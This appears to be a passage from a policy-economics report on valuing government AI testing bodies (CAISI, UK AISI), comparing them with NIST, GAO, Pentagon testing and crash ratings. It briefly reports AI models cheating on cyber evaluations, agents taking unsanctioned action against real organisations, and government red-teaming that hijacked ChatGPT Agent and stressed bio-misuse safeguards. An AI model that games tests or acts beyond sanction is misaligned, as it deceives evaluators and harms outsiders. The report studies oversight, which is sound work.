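Beaumont also reported that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect, the institute's free software for running AI evaluations. In 2026 the institute added a tool that helps evaluators follow long records of an agent's actions, and another that stops a test once further runs would add little. Without this software, other testers would have to write or buy their own, so it resembles the NIST infratechnology whose value economists have estimated.

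According to UK AISI's list of publications, recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model can use this gap to estimate how long it has before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

The number of tests doesn't measure their quality. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that standard limits on computing power can change an agent's measured ability, so two evaluations of the same model could produce different results.

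Testing can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took what the institute called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Mythos 5, tried to compromise software that others rely on. The institute disclosed the incident and changed its security arrangements. In a benefit-cost study, any damage to outsiders and the expense of those changes would count as costs of testing.

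Both governments say the results inform their decisions. The UK institute ran exercises and briefings with national security officials in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the institute's role as building evidence on AI risks for government. But these accounts don't name a decision that changed because of a test. Secrecy may explain part of this, since officials would rarely publish a change in defence plans.

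In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that the committee needed the institute's evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and work.

### Testing AI for federal buyers

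CAISI's agreement with the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, may be the easiest part of CAISI's work to value. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced the agreement in March. The agreement covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models for free.

CAISI will help GSA choose benchmarks, interpret them, and test models on the tasks federal employees do. The two agencies also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA expects this to lower costs, prevent duplicated work and speed up adoption, but its announcement includes no figures.

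An analyst could estimate the saving from a shared evaluation as a replacement cost. In a hypothetical case, 20 agencies would each spend $300,000 to evaluate a model themselves, or $6 million in all. A shared evaluation costs $1 million, and each agency spends $50,000 to adapt it to its own work. The total is $2 million, so sharing the evaluation saves $4 million.

If only eight of the agencies would have tested the model on their own, they would have spent $2.4 million, and the saving would fall to $0.4 million. The other twelve would still gain information they would otherwise lack. Its value depends on whether it leads them to choose a better or cheaper model, and the analyst would have to estimate that value separately.

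GSA would need records from before the agreement of what agencies spent on testing and how long they took to approve a model. Those records may be poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in April 2026 that agencies collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, so a rise in adoption after March 2026 would not by itself show that CAISI's help had worked.

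### From a test to avoided harm

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest public account of what happened after a government test. It describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users on websites and other computer systems, and found two new security flaws. CAISI staff first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

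An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where that person had logged in.

| Step | Public evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test | CAISI had early access and later attacked the released product | Staff time and cost |
| Finding | Two new flaws and a working attack | Whether someone else would have found them, and when |
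| Action | OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day | An independent check of the repair |
| Avoided harm | None | How many users criminals would have attacked, and what each would have lost |

The last row matters most for a return. Suppose there was a 5% chance that criminals would have found the flaws before anyone repaired them. They would then have attacked 40,000 users and succeeded half the time, and each victim would have lost $500. The expected harm is

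5% × 40,000 × 50% × $500 = $500,000

Only the 50% success rate comes from evidence. If the chance of criminals finding the flaws first were 50% instead of 5%, the expected harm would rise to $5 million.

Another way to value the discovery is by the rewards that many software companies pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. In 2025 OpenAI raised its highest reward to $100,000. If outsiders would have found and reported both flaws in time at that price, CAISI saved OpenAI at most $200,000 in rewards. That figure leaves out the losses to users.

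The UK institute tested a different part of the product, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025 it attacked these safeguards and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed some product settings, corrected how it enforced some policies, and retrained some of the software that detects dangerous requests. By the end, a successful attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

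OpenAI had given the institute help that real attackers wouldn't have, including a version of the model without some of its safeguards, access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and an exemption from account bans. This made testing faster, but some of the flaws would have been much harder for a criminal to find, so repairing them prevented less harm. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on the biological safeguards, which might have uncovered some of the same problems.

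The companies' accounts are useful evidence that someone acted on the tests, but a company has reason to describe a government partnership favourably. CAISI uses the same accounts as evidence of its own success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for the "concrete security improvements" that followed CAISI's work.

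A list of repairs also doesn't show how much risk remains. UK AISI wrote in its first trends report that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Repairs may still have helped by making attacks slower and more expensive, but someone would have to measure the extra time and expense to confirm this.

### No published audit or benefit-cost study

No benefit-cost study, business case or outside audit of CAISI or the UK institute appears to be public. The UK's National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, published an overview of the institute's parent department in 2025. *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* lists the institute among the department's responsibilities and notes that work was under way to define outcomes and measures for the department's new priorities.

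In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a parliamentary committee how she would judge success. She listed measures for some of the department's other programmes but none for the AI Security Institute. She planned to track the number and cost of cyberattacks after new security legislation, and the number of large life-science companies on the stock market (Kendall, 2025).

Her letter also gives the department's estimate that each pound of civil public research produces £8 in net benefits in the long run. This estimate is an average across fields from physics to medicine, and the department has not shown that it applies to AI testing.

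A US Senate bill that would establish a centre like CAISI in law lists a section on a progress report in its table of contents. The report could supply the evidence for a later study if it recorded what developers changed after each test.

### How GAO claims $68 for every dollar

GAO sells nothing and can't order an agency to change, so its benefits also depend on other people acting on its findings. In its *Performance and Accountability Report*, it reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits for the fiscal year ending in September 2026. It also counted 1,296 improvements to government programmes without putting a dollar value on them.

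GAO's latest published return, for fiscal 2025, is about $68 per dollar spent. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* bases that figure on $62.7 billion in benefits, which implies a cost of about $920 million. If the cost stayed the same in 2026, the return did too.

GAO's staff must document each claim under rules that its annual reports have described for years. The agency or Congress must have completed or nearly completed the action, usually within the previous two years. Staff must link the action to GAO's work, base the estimate of the action's value on figures from outside GAO, and subtract the costs of making the change. For a cut in yearly operating costs, they typically count two years of savings and at most five, even if the savings are permanent.

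The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, claimed tens of billions of dollars in savings on its website. GAO found that it had taken credit for savings that never happened or that nobody could substantiate, according to Robles (2026), in *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds*.

GAO's return mostly measures money the federal government saves or collects, so it is not a social benefit-cost ratio. For example, GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) cites a 2025 law as a decision that GAO's work informed, with an estimated saving of $191 billion over a decade. The law limits how states use taxes to fund their share of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

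A state that raises its own taxes to replace the lost federal money moves the cost from one group of taxpayers to another. If it cuts care instead, GAO doesn't subtract the loss to patients from its figure. The $191 billion is also three times GAO's total benefits for 2025, so GAO can't have counted all of it that year.

The evidence that GAO's work caused the action is also weak. GAO's rules require a link between the two, but not proof that Congress would otherwise have done nothing. Lawmakers looking for savings might have limited the state taxes anyway, and other researchers had recommended limiting them.

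A few very large claims can also dominate the results. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (April 2025) reported an average return of $123 per dollar over six years, nearly twice the return for 2025. The average was high mainly because GAO reported $214.7 billion in benefits for fiscal 2019, much of it from changes to Pentagon weapons programmes. Benefits in the other five years averaged about $67 billion a year.

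An AI testing body could adopt the rule of taking credit only for actions that somebody has completed. Under that rule, CAISI could count the two repairs to ChatGPT Agent, but not an evaluation that officials read but didn't act on. The body couldn't copy the dollar figure, because most of its benefits don't appear in a government budget.

### The Pentagon's testing office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of new weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. Congress created it in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons.

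In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

Very little of that could come from salaries. If each of the 48 lost posts cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save $12 million a year. Nearly all the rest would have to come from contractors and other spending on tests. Some of it would not be a saving if the armed services then paid for the same work themselves.

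Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" to military oversight. He argued that the smaller office might not be able to supervise important programmes properly, which would put troops and public money at risk.

Neither side estimated what the office's findings were worth. The Pentagon spends more than $300 billion a year developing and buying equipment, so the cuts would do more harm than good if weaker testing reduced the value of that equipment by more than about 0.1%. This break-even figure doesn't show that the office had improved weapons by that much.

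Hegseth also wanted to deliver weapons faster. In a 2011 review of late programmes, the office had found that most had performance problems that tests exposed, and few were late because of difficulties with the tests themselves. The office stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the distinction matters for AI too. If a test reveals a dangerous flaw and the developer takes two months to repair it, the flaw caused most of the delay.

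### Crash tests and drivers' deaths

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US government agency, has published crash-test results since the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began its own ratings in 1995. Carmakers can sell a vehicle with a poor rating as long as it meets legal safety standards, so the ratings influence them mainly through buyers and publicity.

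In 1994, Charles Kahane of NHTSA studied head-on collisions between two cars to find out whether the test results predicted real deaths. People who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully, which could explain their lower death rate. Studying head-on collisions addresses this problem because both drivers are in the same crash. Kahane compared belted drivers and adjusted for car weight and the drivers' age and sex. He found that drivers of cars with better test results had about a 20% to 25% lower risk of death.

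Lower risk in better-rated cars doesn't prove that the ratings made the cars safer. Carmakers might have made the same changes because of new laws or better materials. A later IIHS test provides stronger evidence that ratings affected design.

In 2012 IIHS began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier. Three of the first 11 cars received one of the top two ratings. Carmakers strengthened that corner, and many later models did well. In 2016 IIHS took seven small sport utility vehicles with the best driver's-side rating and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one performed well enough for the best rating.

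Both sides of a car have the same maker, model year and legal requirements, so the difference in protection between them is good evidence that carmakers had responded to the test. It also shows that the response was weak, since many had not given the passenger the same protection as the driver. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side as well.

An AI developer could likewise block the exact attacks in a government test and leave similar ones open. The car researchers could also use a US national record of fatal crashes that identifies each vehicle, but no similar record links AI-assisted crimes to the model involved. Crash conditions also change slowly, while criminals look for new attacks when an old one stops working.

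### How AI bodies could measure their effect

AI testing bodies could record how secure a system is before they begin work. An outside team might attack it for a fixed number of hours, then do so again after the developer has made repairs. If the first successful attack took 10 hours before the repairs and 40 hours after, the system has become harder to break. But developers also improve safeguards on their own. If a comparable system that the government did not test went from 10 hours to 25 over the same period, only 15 of the extra 30 hours would be due to the government's work.

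A log of repairs would help analysts follow each finding. It could record when the flaw was found, how severe it was, when it was repaired and the result of a second test. It should also state whether the developer or another tester already knew about the flaw. The body could keep the details secret and publish yearly totals.

The overlap between testers can also show how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted the method to errors in code. If a company finds 30 flaws, CAISI finds 12, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is

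30 × 12 / 6 = 60

Together, the two teams found 36 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 24 or so undiscovered. CAISI found 6 that the company had missed, and the other 6 in its count would have been found without it. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

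The crash tests suggest an experiment that would work even with few developers. Suppose an AI agent has 40 functions, such as reading email or editing files. CAISI chooses 20 at random and tests them. After the developer makes repairs, a separate team spends equal time attacking all 40 functions. It finds 6 serious flaws in the functions CAISI tested and 14 in the others, so CAISI's work appears to have removed 8. If the work cost $4 million, that is $500,000 per serious flaw removed.

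One product would not be enough to establish a benefit, because with such small counts the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17, which includes zero. Three products with the same results would give a difference of 24, with an interval of about 9 to 39. The experiment could understate the benefit if a repair to the underlying model also protected the untested functions, and overstate it if the developer neglected those functions because it expected CAISI not to test them.

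Comparing models tested early with models tested late would measure the value of testing earlier, not the value of testing itself, because both groups eventually get tested. A fair comparison would also adjust for popularity, because a model with ten times as many users will attract more attackers and more reports of flaws even if it is equally secure. Analysts could avoid this problem by having the same team attack every model for the same number of hours.

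Surveys would suit the software and guidance better than experiments would, because many organisations use these products. The UK institute could ask a random sample of Inspect users what they did before adopting it, how many hours it saves them, and whether, without it, they would have shared the cost of an alternative or each built their own.

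## Whether returns from one mandate hold for another

There is no public benefit-cost study of CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, so any figure for their returns would have to be based on values measured for another programme, a method economists call benefit transfer. When environmental economists tested this method, the typical error was about 39%, even though they compared things much more alike than fuel standards and AI models. Analysts can use NIST's results to help estimate the value of an AI body's shared test tools and some of its standards, but the results are of little use for valuing its security tests or its advice to officials.

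### Copying a value or adjusting it

Original studies are slow and expensive, so analysts often reuse results from old ones, a practice called benefit transfer. It is the main way the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) puts a money value on the benefits of its regulations. Boyle, Parmeter and colleagues call the place with an original study the "study site" and the place that needs an estimate the "policy site".

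The simplest version copies a single value. In an example from EPA's guidelines, a study finds that each household would pay $20 for a one-unit improvement on a scale of water quality. If a new policy would improve the water by three units for 100,000 households, the estimated benefit is

$20 × 3 × 100,000 = $6 million

The new households may be poorer, however, or their water may already be cleaner. A function transfer adjusts for such differences. Suppose the original study found that

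Value per unit = $8 + $0.30 for each $1,000 of income − $1 for each point of current water quality

At the study site, the average income was $60,000 and the water scored 6, which gives $20. At the new site, the average income is $40,000 and the water scores 8, which gives $12. The benefit at the new site is then $3.6 million, and copying the $20 would overstate it by two thirds.

The function still relies on the assumption that people at both sites have similar tastes. If people fish in the river at the new site but didn't at the old one, two households with the same income and the same water could value an improvement very differently.

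Researchers in other fields are also considering the method. *Do We Always Need a New Preference Study* (Bui, Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2025) used guidelines from environmental economics to assess whether studies of patients' treatment preferences were ready for reuse. These studies are expensive and burden patients, yet researchers rarely reuse the findings.

### How large the errors are

To test a transfer, researchers take a place that has its own study, predict its value from studies done elsewhere, and compare the two:

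Transfer error = |transferred value − measured value| / measured value

Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors*, collected 1,071 benefit transfer errors from 31 studies and found a median of 39%. In a 2015 review, Rosenberger found medians of 36% for function transfers and 45% for copied values. Individual errors range from a few percentage points to 100% or more, according to Rosenberger and Stanley (2006) in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*.

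With an error of 39%, a transferred value of $10 million could mean a measured value of $7.2 million (10 / 1.39) or $16.4 million (10 / 0.61). A programme with a transferred benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 could have a true ratio of 0.9 or 2.0. Half of the errors in the tests were larger than 39%.

Function transfers were more accurate than copied values in Kaul and colleagues' data. But Bateman, Brouwer and colleagues, in *Making benefit transfers work*, recommend copying a simple average when the sites are similar and using a function only when they differ. Each adjustment relies on an estimate that may be wrong, so adjusting for small differences can add more error than it removes.

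Larger databases have not solved the problem:

- Magalhães Filho, Roebeling and colleagues (2021), in *A Global Meta-Analysis for Estimating Local Ecosystem Service Value Functions*, used 636 values for ecosystems such as coral reefs and grasslands. Their functions usually predicted better than a simple average but explained only 19% to 46% of the variation, and the errors could still be large. They also note that economists have no agreed limit on how large an error is acceptable.
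- *Property Values, Water Quality, and Benefit Transfer* (2022) combined 656 estimates of how water quality affects American house prices. The errors were large when the model predicted values outside its own data.
- De Salvo, Giuffrida and colleagues, in *A global spatial meta-regression analysis of mangrove valuation studies*, published in January 2026, used 506 values from 106 studies. They left out one site at a time and predicted its values from the others, as an analyst would have to do for a new site. Accounting for links between neighbouring sites improved the predictions only marginally.

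A small transfer error doesn't prove that a value is right. Kaul and colleagues found smaller errors for contingent valuation, the survey method that Rowe and colleagues used for the search programme TREC. This could be partly because two surveys with the same flaw give similar answers. If a high starting figure inflated the TREC responses, it would probably also inflate responses to a second survey with the same design, and the transfer error would be small.

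### What a sound transfer needs

According to EPA, the thing people value should be the same in the old study and the new case, including its scale and the available substitutes. The starting conditions, the size of the change and the people affected should be similar. EPA advises against transferring results for things with unique attributes, such as a national park, and for changes of a very different size from the one studied.

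Rosenberger and Stanley identify three sources of error in applying one study's results to another case, and all three affect NIST's results. The first is measurement error in the original study, such as a company's poor guess about what it would have spent. The second is the difference between the two cases. The third is selective publication, and NIST's choice of projects with a visible effect on industry skews its results in a similar way.

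Benefit-cost ratios also transfer poorly from one programme to another. EPA's $20 is a value per household for a defined improvement, so an analyst can multiply it by the number of households and the size of the improvement. A benefit-cost ratio combines the number of users, the saving for each, the useful life of the work and the cost of producing it, so two programmes that save each user the same amount can have very different ratios. An analyst would do better to transfer the saving per user and find the other numbers for the new programme.

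### How the two mandates differ

| Question | NIST's industrial measurement work | An AI body with a security mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the output? | Instrument makers, laboratories, manufacturers and their customers | AI developers, security officials and agencies that buy AI |
| What is the main benefit? | Cheaper research, production and sales | Less harm to outsiders and better government decisions |
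| Who would have replaced it? | Companies, industry groups or foreign laboratories | Developers and non-profits for open tests, other agencies for classified ones |
| How long does it last? | Analysts counted about 3 to 20 years | Perhaps months for a report on one model, years for a method |
| Can the body publish it? | Usually | Often only in part |
| Who has to act on it? | Users, who gain from doing so | Developers or officials, who may gain little |

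Link and Scott write that shared technical tools have economic value only if people use them widely and uniformly. But publishing a report on how to break an AI model's safeguards can reduce its value as more people read it, because some readers may be attackers.

The incentives also differ, because a laboratory that adopts a better reference material has fewer disputes with its own customers, while a developer that delays a model because of a security test mostly protects other people.

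A function transfer could adjust for some of these differences, such as the number of users and the useful life, because both are numerical and differed among the NIST studies. But it can adjust only for factors that vary in its underlying data. Nearly all the benefits in the NIST studies were savings to industry, so those studies can't be used to estimate how the return changes when the main benefit is prevented harm. Sixteen results would also be too few to separate the effects of six factors.

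### The case for using NIST's results

The economics of sharing a test method are the same whether the method measures sulphur in fuel or an AI model's hacking ability. TREC's shared tasks and scoring also closely resemble those of an AI benchmark.

Leech and colleagues found benefits from encryption that companies could value in dollars, even though it was security work. Many victims of AI security failures will also be companies. A bank whose AI agent leaks customer records, for example, will know roughly what the leak cost, so a survey could record part of the benefit of preventing another leak.

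Buyers of AI need trusted tests for the same reason that buyers of fuel or optical fibre do. Link and Scott describe how standard acceptance tests, which check that a product meets its specification, lower the cost of each sale and help new products spread. Without an accepted test, every hospital buying an AI system would have to check the supplier's claims itself or trust them.

CAISI works on security, but its mandate also includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, which is traditional NIST work. NIST's evidence applies well to that part of the mandate.

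### The case against

The measured returns are mostly costs that industry avoided, but a security test may raise industry's costs. Suppose a government test appears to find a dangerous flaw. The developer saves the $0.2 million it would have spent on an outside test but loses $8 million to repairs and delay. The repairs prevent $100 million of damage to other people if the flaw is real, and none if the finding is a false alarm.

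| Effect ($m, before the cost of the government's test) | Real flaw | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on an outside test | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Repairs and delay | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| **Benefit to the developer** | **−7.8** | **−7.8** |
| Damage to others prevented | +100.0 | 0 |
| **Benefit to society** | **+92.2** | **−7.8** |

A survey of developers like those in the NIST studies would produce the same result in both cases, so a very valuable test and a useless one would both look harmful. This is a more serious problem than a 39% error, because better data from the same people wouldn't fix it.

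The encryption study is also an imperfect comparison for AI evaluation. Nine of the ten kinds of benefit it counted were ordinary business gains, and the tenth was avoided data breaches. Companies were protected as soon as they installed the new cipher, but a test report protects nobody until someone fixes the flaw or withholds the model. The closest AI equivalent of an encryption standard would be a safeguard that developers could install.

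The conditions for a sound transfer also do not hold for the security work. It differs from industrial measurement in what people value and who benefits, and the possible change ranges from a small theft to a national disaster. Nobody has tested how accurately a return on industrial measurement predicts a return on security testing, so the 39% figure does not apply to that transfer.

I find this case decisive for the security work but much weaker for tools that many organisations share.

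### Judging each part separately

| Part of the work | Closest past evidence | How well it applies | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test tools | TREC | Well, after adjustment | Replacement cost |
| Standards | Encryption and product-data standards | Partly | Survey of adopters, including their costs |
| Security tests | Crash-test ratings | Poorly | Cost per flaw removed and break-even analysis |
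| Advice to officials | GAO's claimed savings | Hardly at all | Value of information |

**Shared test tools.** Take an older measurement tool that cost $10 million and saved 100 laboratories $100,000 each a year for ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the benefits are worth $70.2 million and the ratio is 7.0. A new AI test tool costs the same and saves each user the same amount, but only 60 organisations use it and it lasts three years. The benefits are then

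60 × $100,000 × 2.624 = $15.7 million

Here 2.624 is the present value of $1 a year for three years. The ratio is 1.6, so using the older tool's 7.0 would have overstated the return more than fourfold. If the estimated saving per user were up to 39% too high or too low, the ratio would be between 1.1 and 2.6, and the tool would still be worth its cost.

The public tool must also fill a gap left by industry. Link and Scott advise NIST to check, before it starts a project, that industry would otherwise invest too little. IFP thinks industry is already very good at testing general capabilities and would assign few CAISI staff to it. A public test of general capabilities may therefore replace work of similar quality, while a method for finding back doors is more likely to add something new.

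**Standards.** The encryption results apply best to standards that let different companies' systems work together. If AI agents from many suppliers have to exchange information, one common format could save each supplier from supporting several. A security guideline differs because most of its value comes from preventing incidents, and each company has to pay to follow it. For example, if a guideline costs $3 million to write and $20,000 for each company to adopt, and saves each company $50,000, it breaks even with 100 adopters.

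Analysts could survey adopters, but they should start before the standard comes out. Link and Scott recommend that project managers stay in contact with users throughout the supply chain and collect data on costs and benefits as they arise.

No industrial return applies to security tests, so analysts could start with cost-effectiveness, which EPA defines as cost per unit of a result that has no dollar value. Suppose CAISI spends $500,000 for each serious flaw that developers repair, and a private contractor would spend $300,000 for each equally serious flaw. The contractor would be the better choice, but the comparison wouldn't show that either is worth paying for.

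At $500,000 per flaw, each repair has to prevent at least that much expected harm to break even. If criminals would have had a 5% chance of exploiting the flaw, the resulting damage would have to be at least $10 million.

Better records could replace some of the guesses. IFP describes plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, to which banks, utilities and other critical services would report attacks that used AI. The reports could help show how often criminals exploit certain kinds of flaws and what the attacks cost, but they would be much less useful for assessing disasters that have never happened.

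IFP lists questions that CAISI might help answer for officials, such as how far American developers lead Chinese ones and what that means for export controls. The value of an answer depends on the decision it changes. GAO can claim savings when Congress cuts a programme, but a better export rule may not save the government any money.

Secrecy would prevent an ordinary survey. Link and Scott list expert panels among the techniques that can support an economic study. A panel with security clearances could read a random sample of briefings and interview the officials who received them. If it read 30 of a year's 200 briefings and found that three had changed a decision, the best estimate for the year would be 20 such briefings. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 50. The panel would still have to judge whether each change was an improvement.

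EPA also warns that the value of one thing plus the value a second adds to it must equal the value of both together. Suppose a test tool alone would save evaluators $3 million and a reporting standard alone would save $2 million, but both together would save $4 million because some of the savings overlap. Once the tool exists, the standard adds only $1 million. Transferring a separate value for each would give $5 million, which is $1 million too high.

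An analyst could then combine the parts without inventing a return for all of them. In the example below, the ratios and the division of CAISI's $27 million request are invented.

| Part | Cost ($m) | Ratio | Benefit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test tools | 7 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Standards | 4 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Security tests and advice | 16 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 27 | | At least 23.2 |

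The security tests and advice should have to produce at least $16 million in benefits, which is what they cost. The body as a whole would break even if they produced $3.8 million, but the country would then be $12.2 million better off dropping them, if the tools and standards could continue without them.

### Why multiplying a budget by 47 is wrong

Multiplying the $27 million request by NIST's average ratio of 47 gives a benefit of about $1.3 billion, or $3.9 billion for IFP's $84 million. NIST offers some support for this kind of calculation by arguing that its studies cover enough technologies and industries to be a "good indicator of past and potential economic impacts".

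A wide range of past projects helps estimate the returns of a new one only if the new one resembles some of them. None of the 16 studies covers a programme whose main product is information about the dangers of particular products. The estimate also depends heavily on which study is used. The $27 million would produce $108 million in benefits at the cholesterol ratio of 4, and $6.7 billion at the highest access-control ratio, 249.

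The calculation would have other faults even for an ordinary NIST laboratory. The 47 is an average of separate ratios, not the return on all the money NIST spent. The studies also generally compare benefits with the combined costs to government and industry, while a budget covers only the government's share.

An average return doesn't show what more money would achieve. Suppose CAISI spends its first $10 million testing the most dangerous models, which produces $70 million in benefits. It then spends another $17 million testing less risky models, which produces $14 million in benefits. The ratio of benefits to costs is 3.1 for the whole $27 million, but only 0.8 for the extra $17 million. In that case, Congress should fund only the first tests, even if the average was measured perfectly.

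### Why a missing return isn't a low return

The lack of a study would be evidence against CAISI only if a valuable body would probably have produced a good result by now. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the centre has a high return. A careful study would find clear benefits 80% of the time if the return were high and 20% of the time if it were low. If analysts carried out the study and found no clear benefits, the chance of a high return would fall to

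(50% × 20%) / (50% × 20% + 50% × 80%) = 20%

The lack of a study is not evidence that a return is high or low, so a 50% chance that it is high stays at 50%. Leaving an unmeasured benefit out of a table has the same effect as assuming it is zero. The EPA tells its analysts to describe important benefits they can't measure, and to explain why they couldn't measure them and why they may matter.

CAISI and the UK institute are also young, and a study done too early can miss much of a programme's benefit. But the lack of a study could eventually become weak evidence of a low return, because NIST tends to study projects that seem to have succeeded. If CAISI had kept good records for ten years and NIST still hadn't commissioned a study, it might be because NIST's managers expected a poor result.
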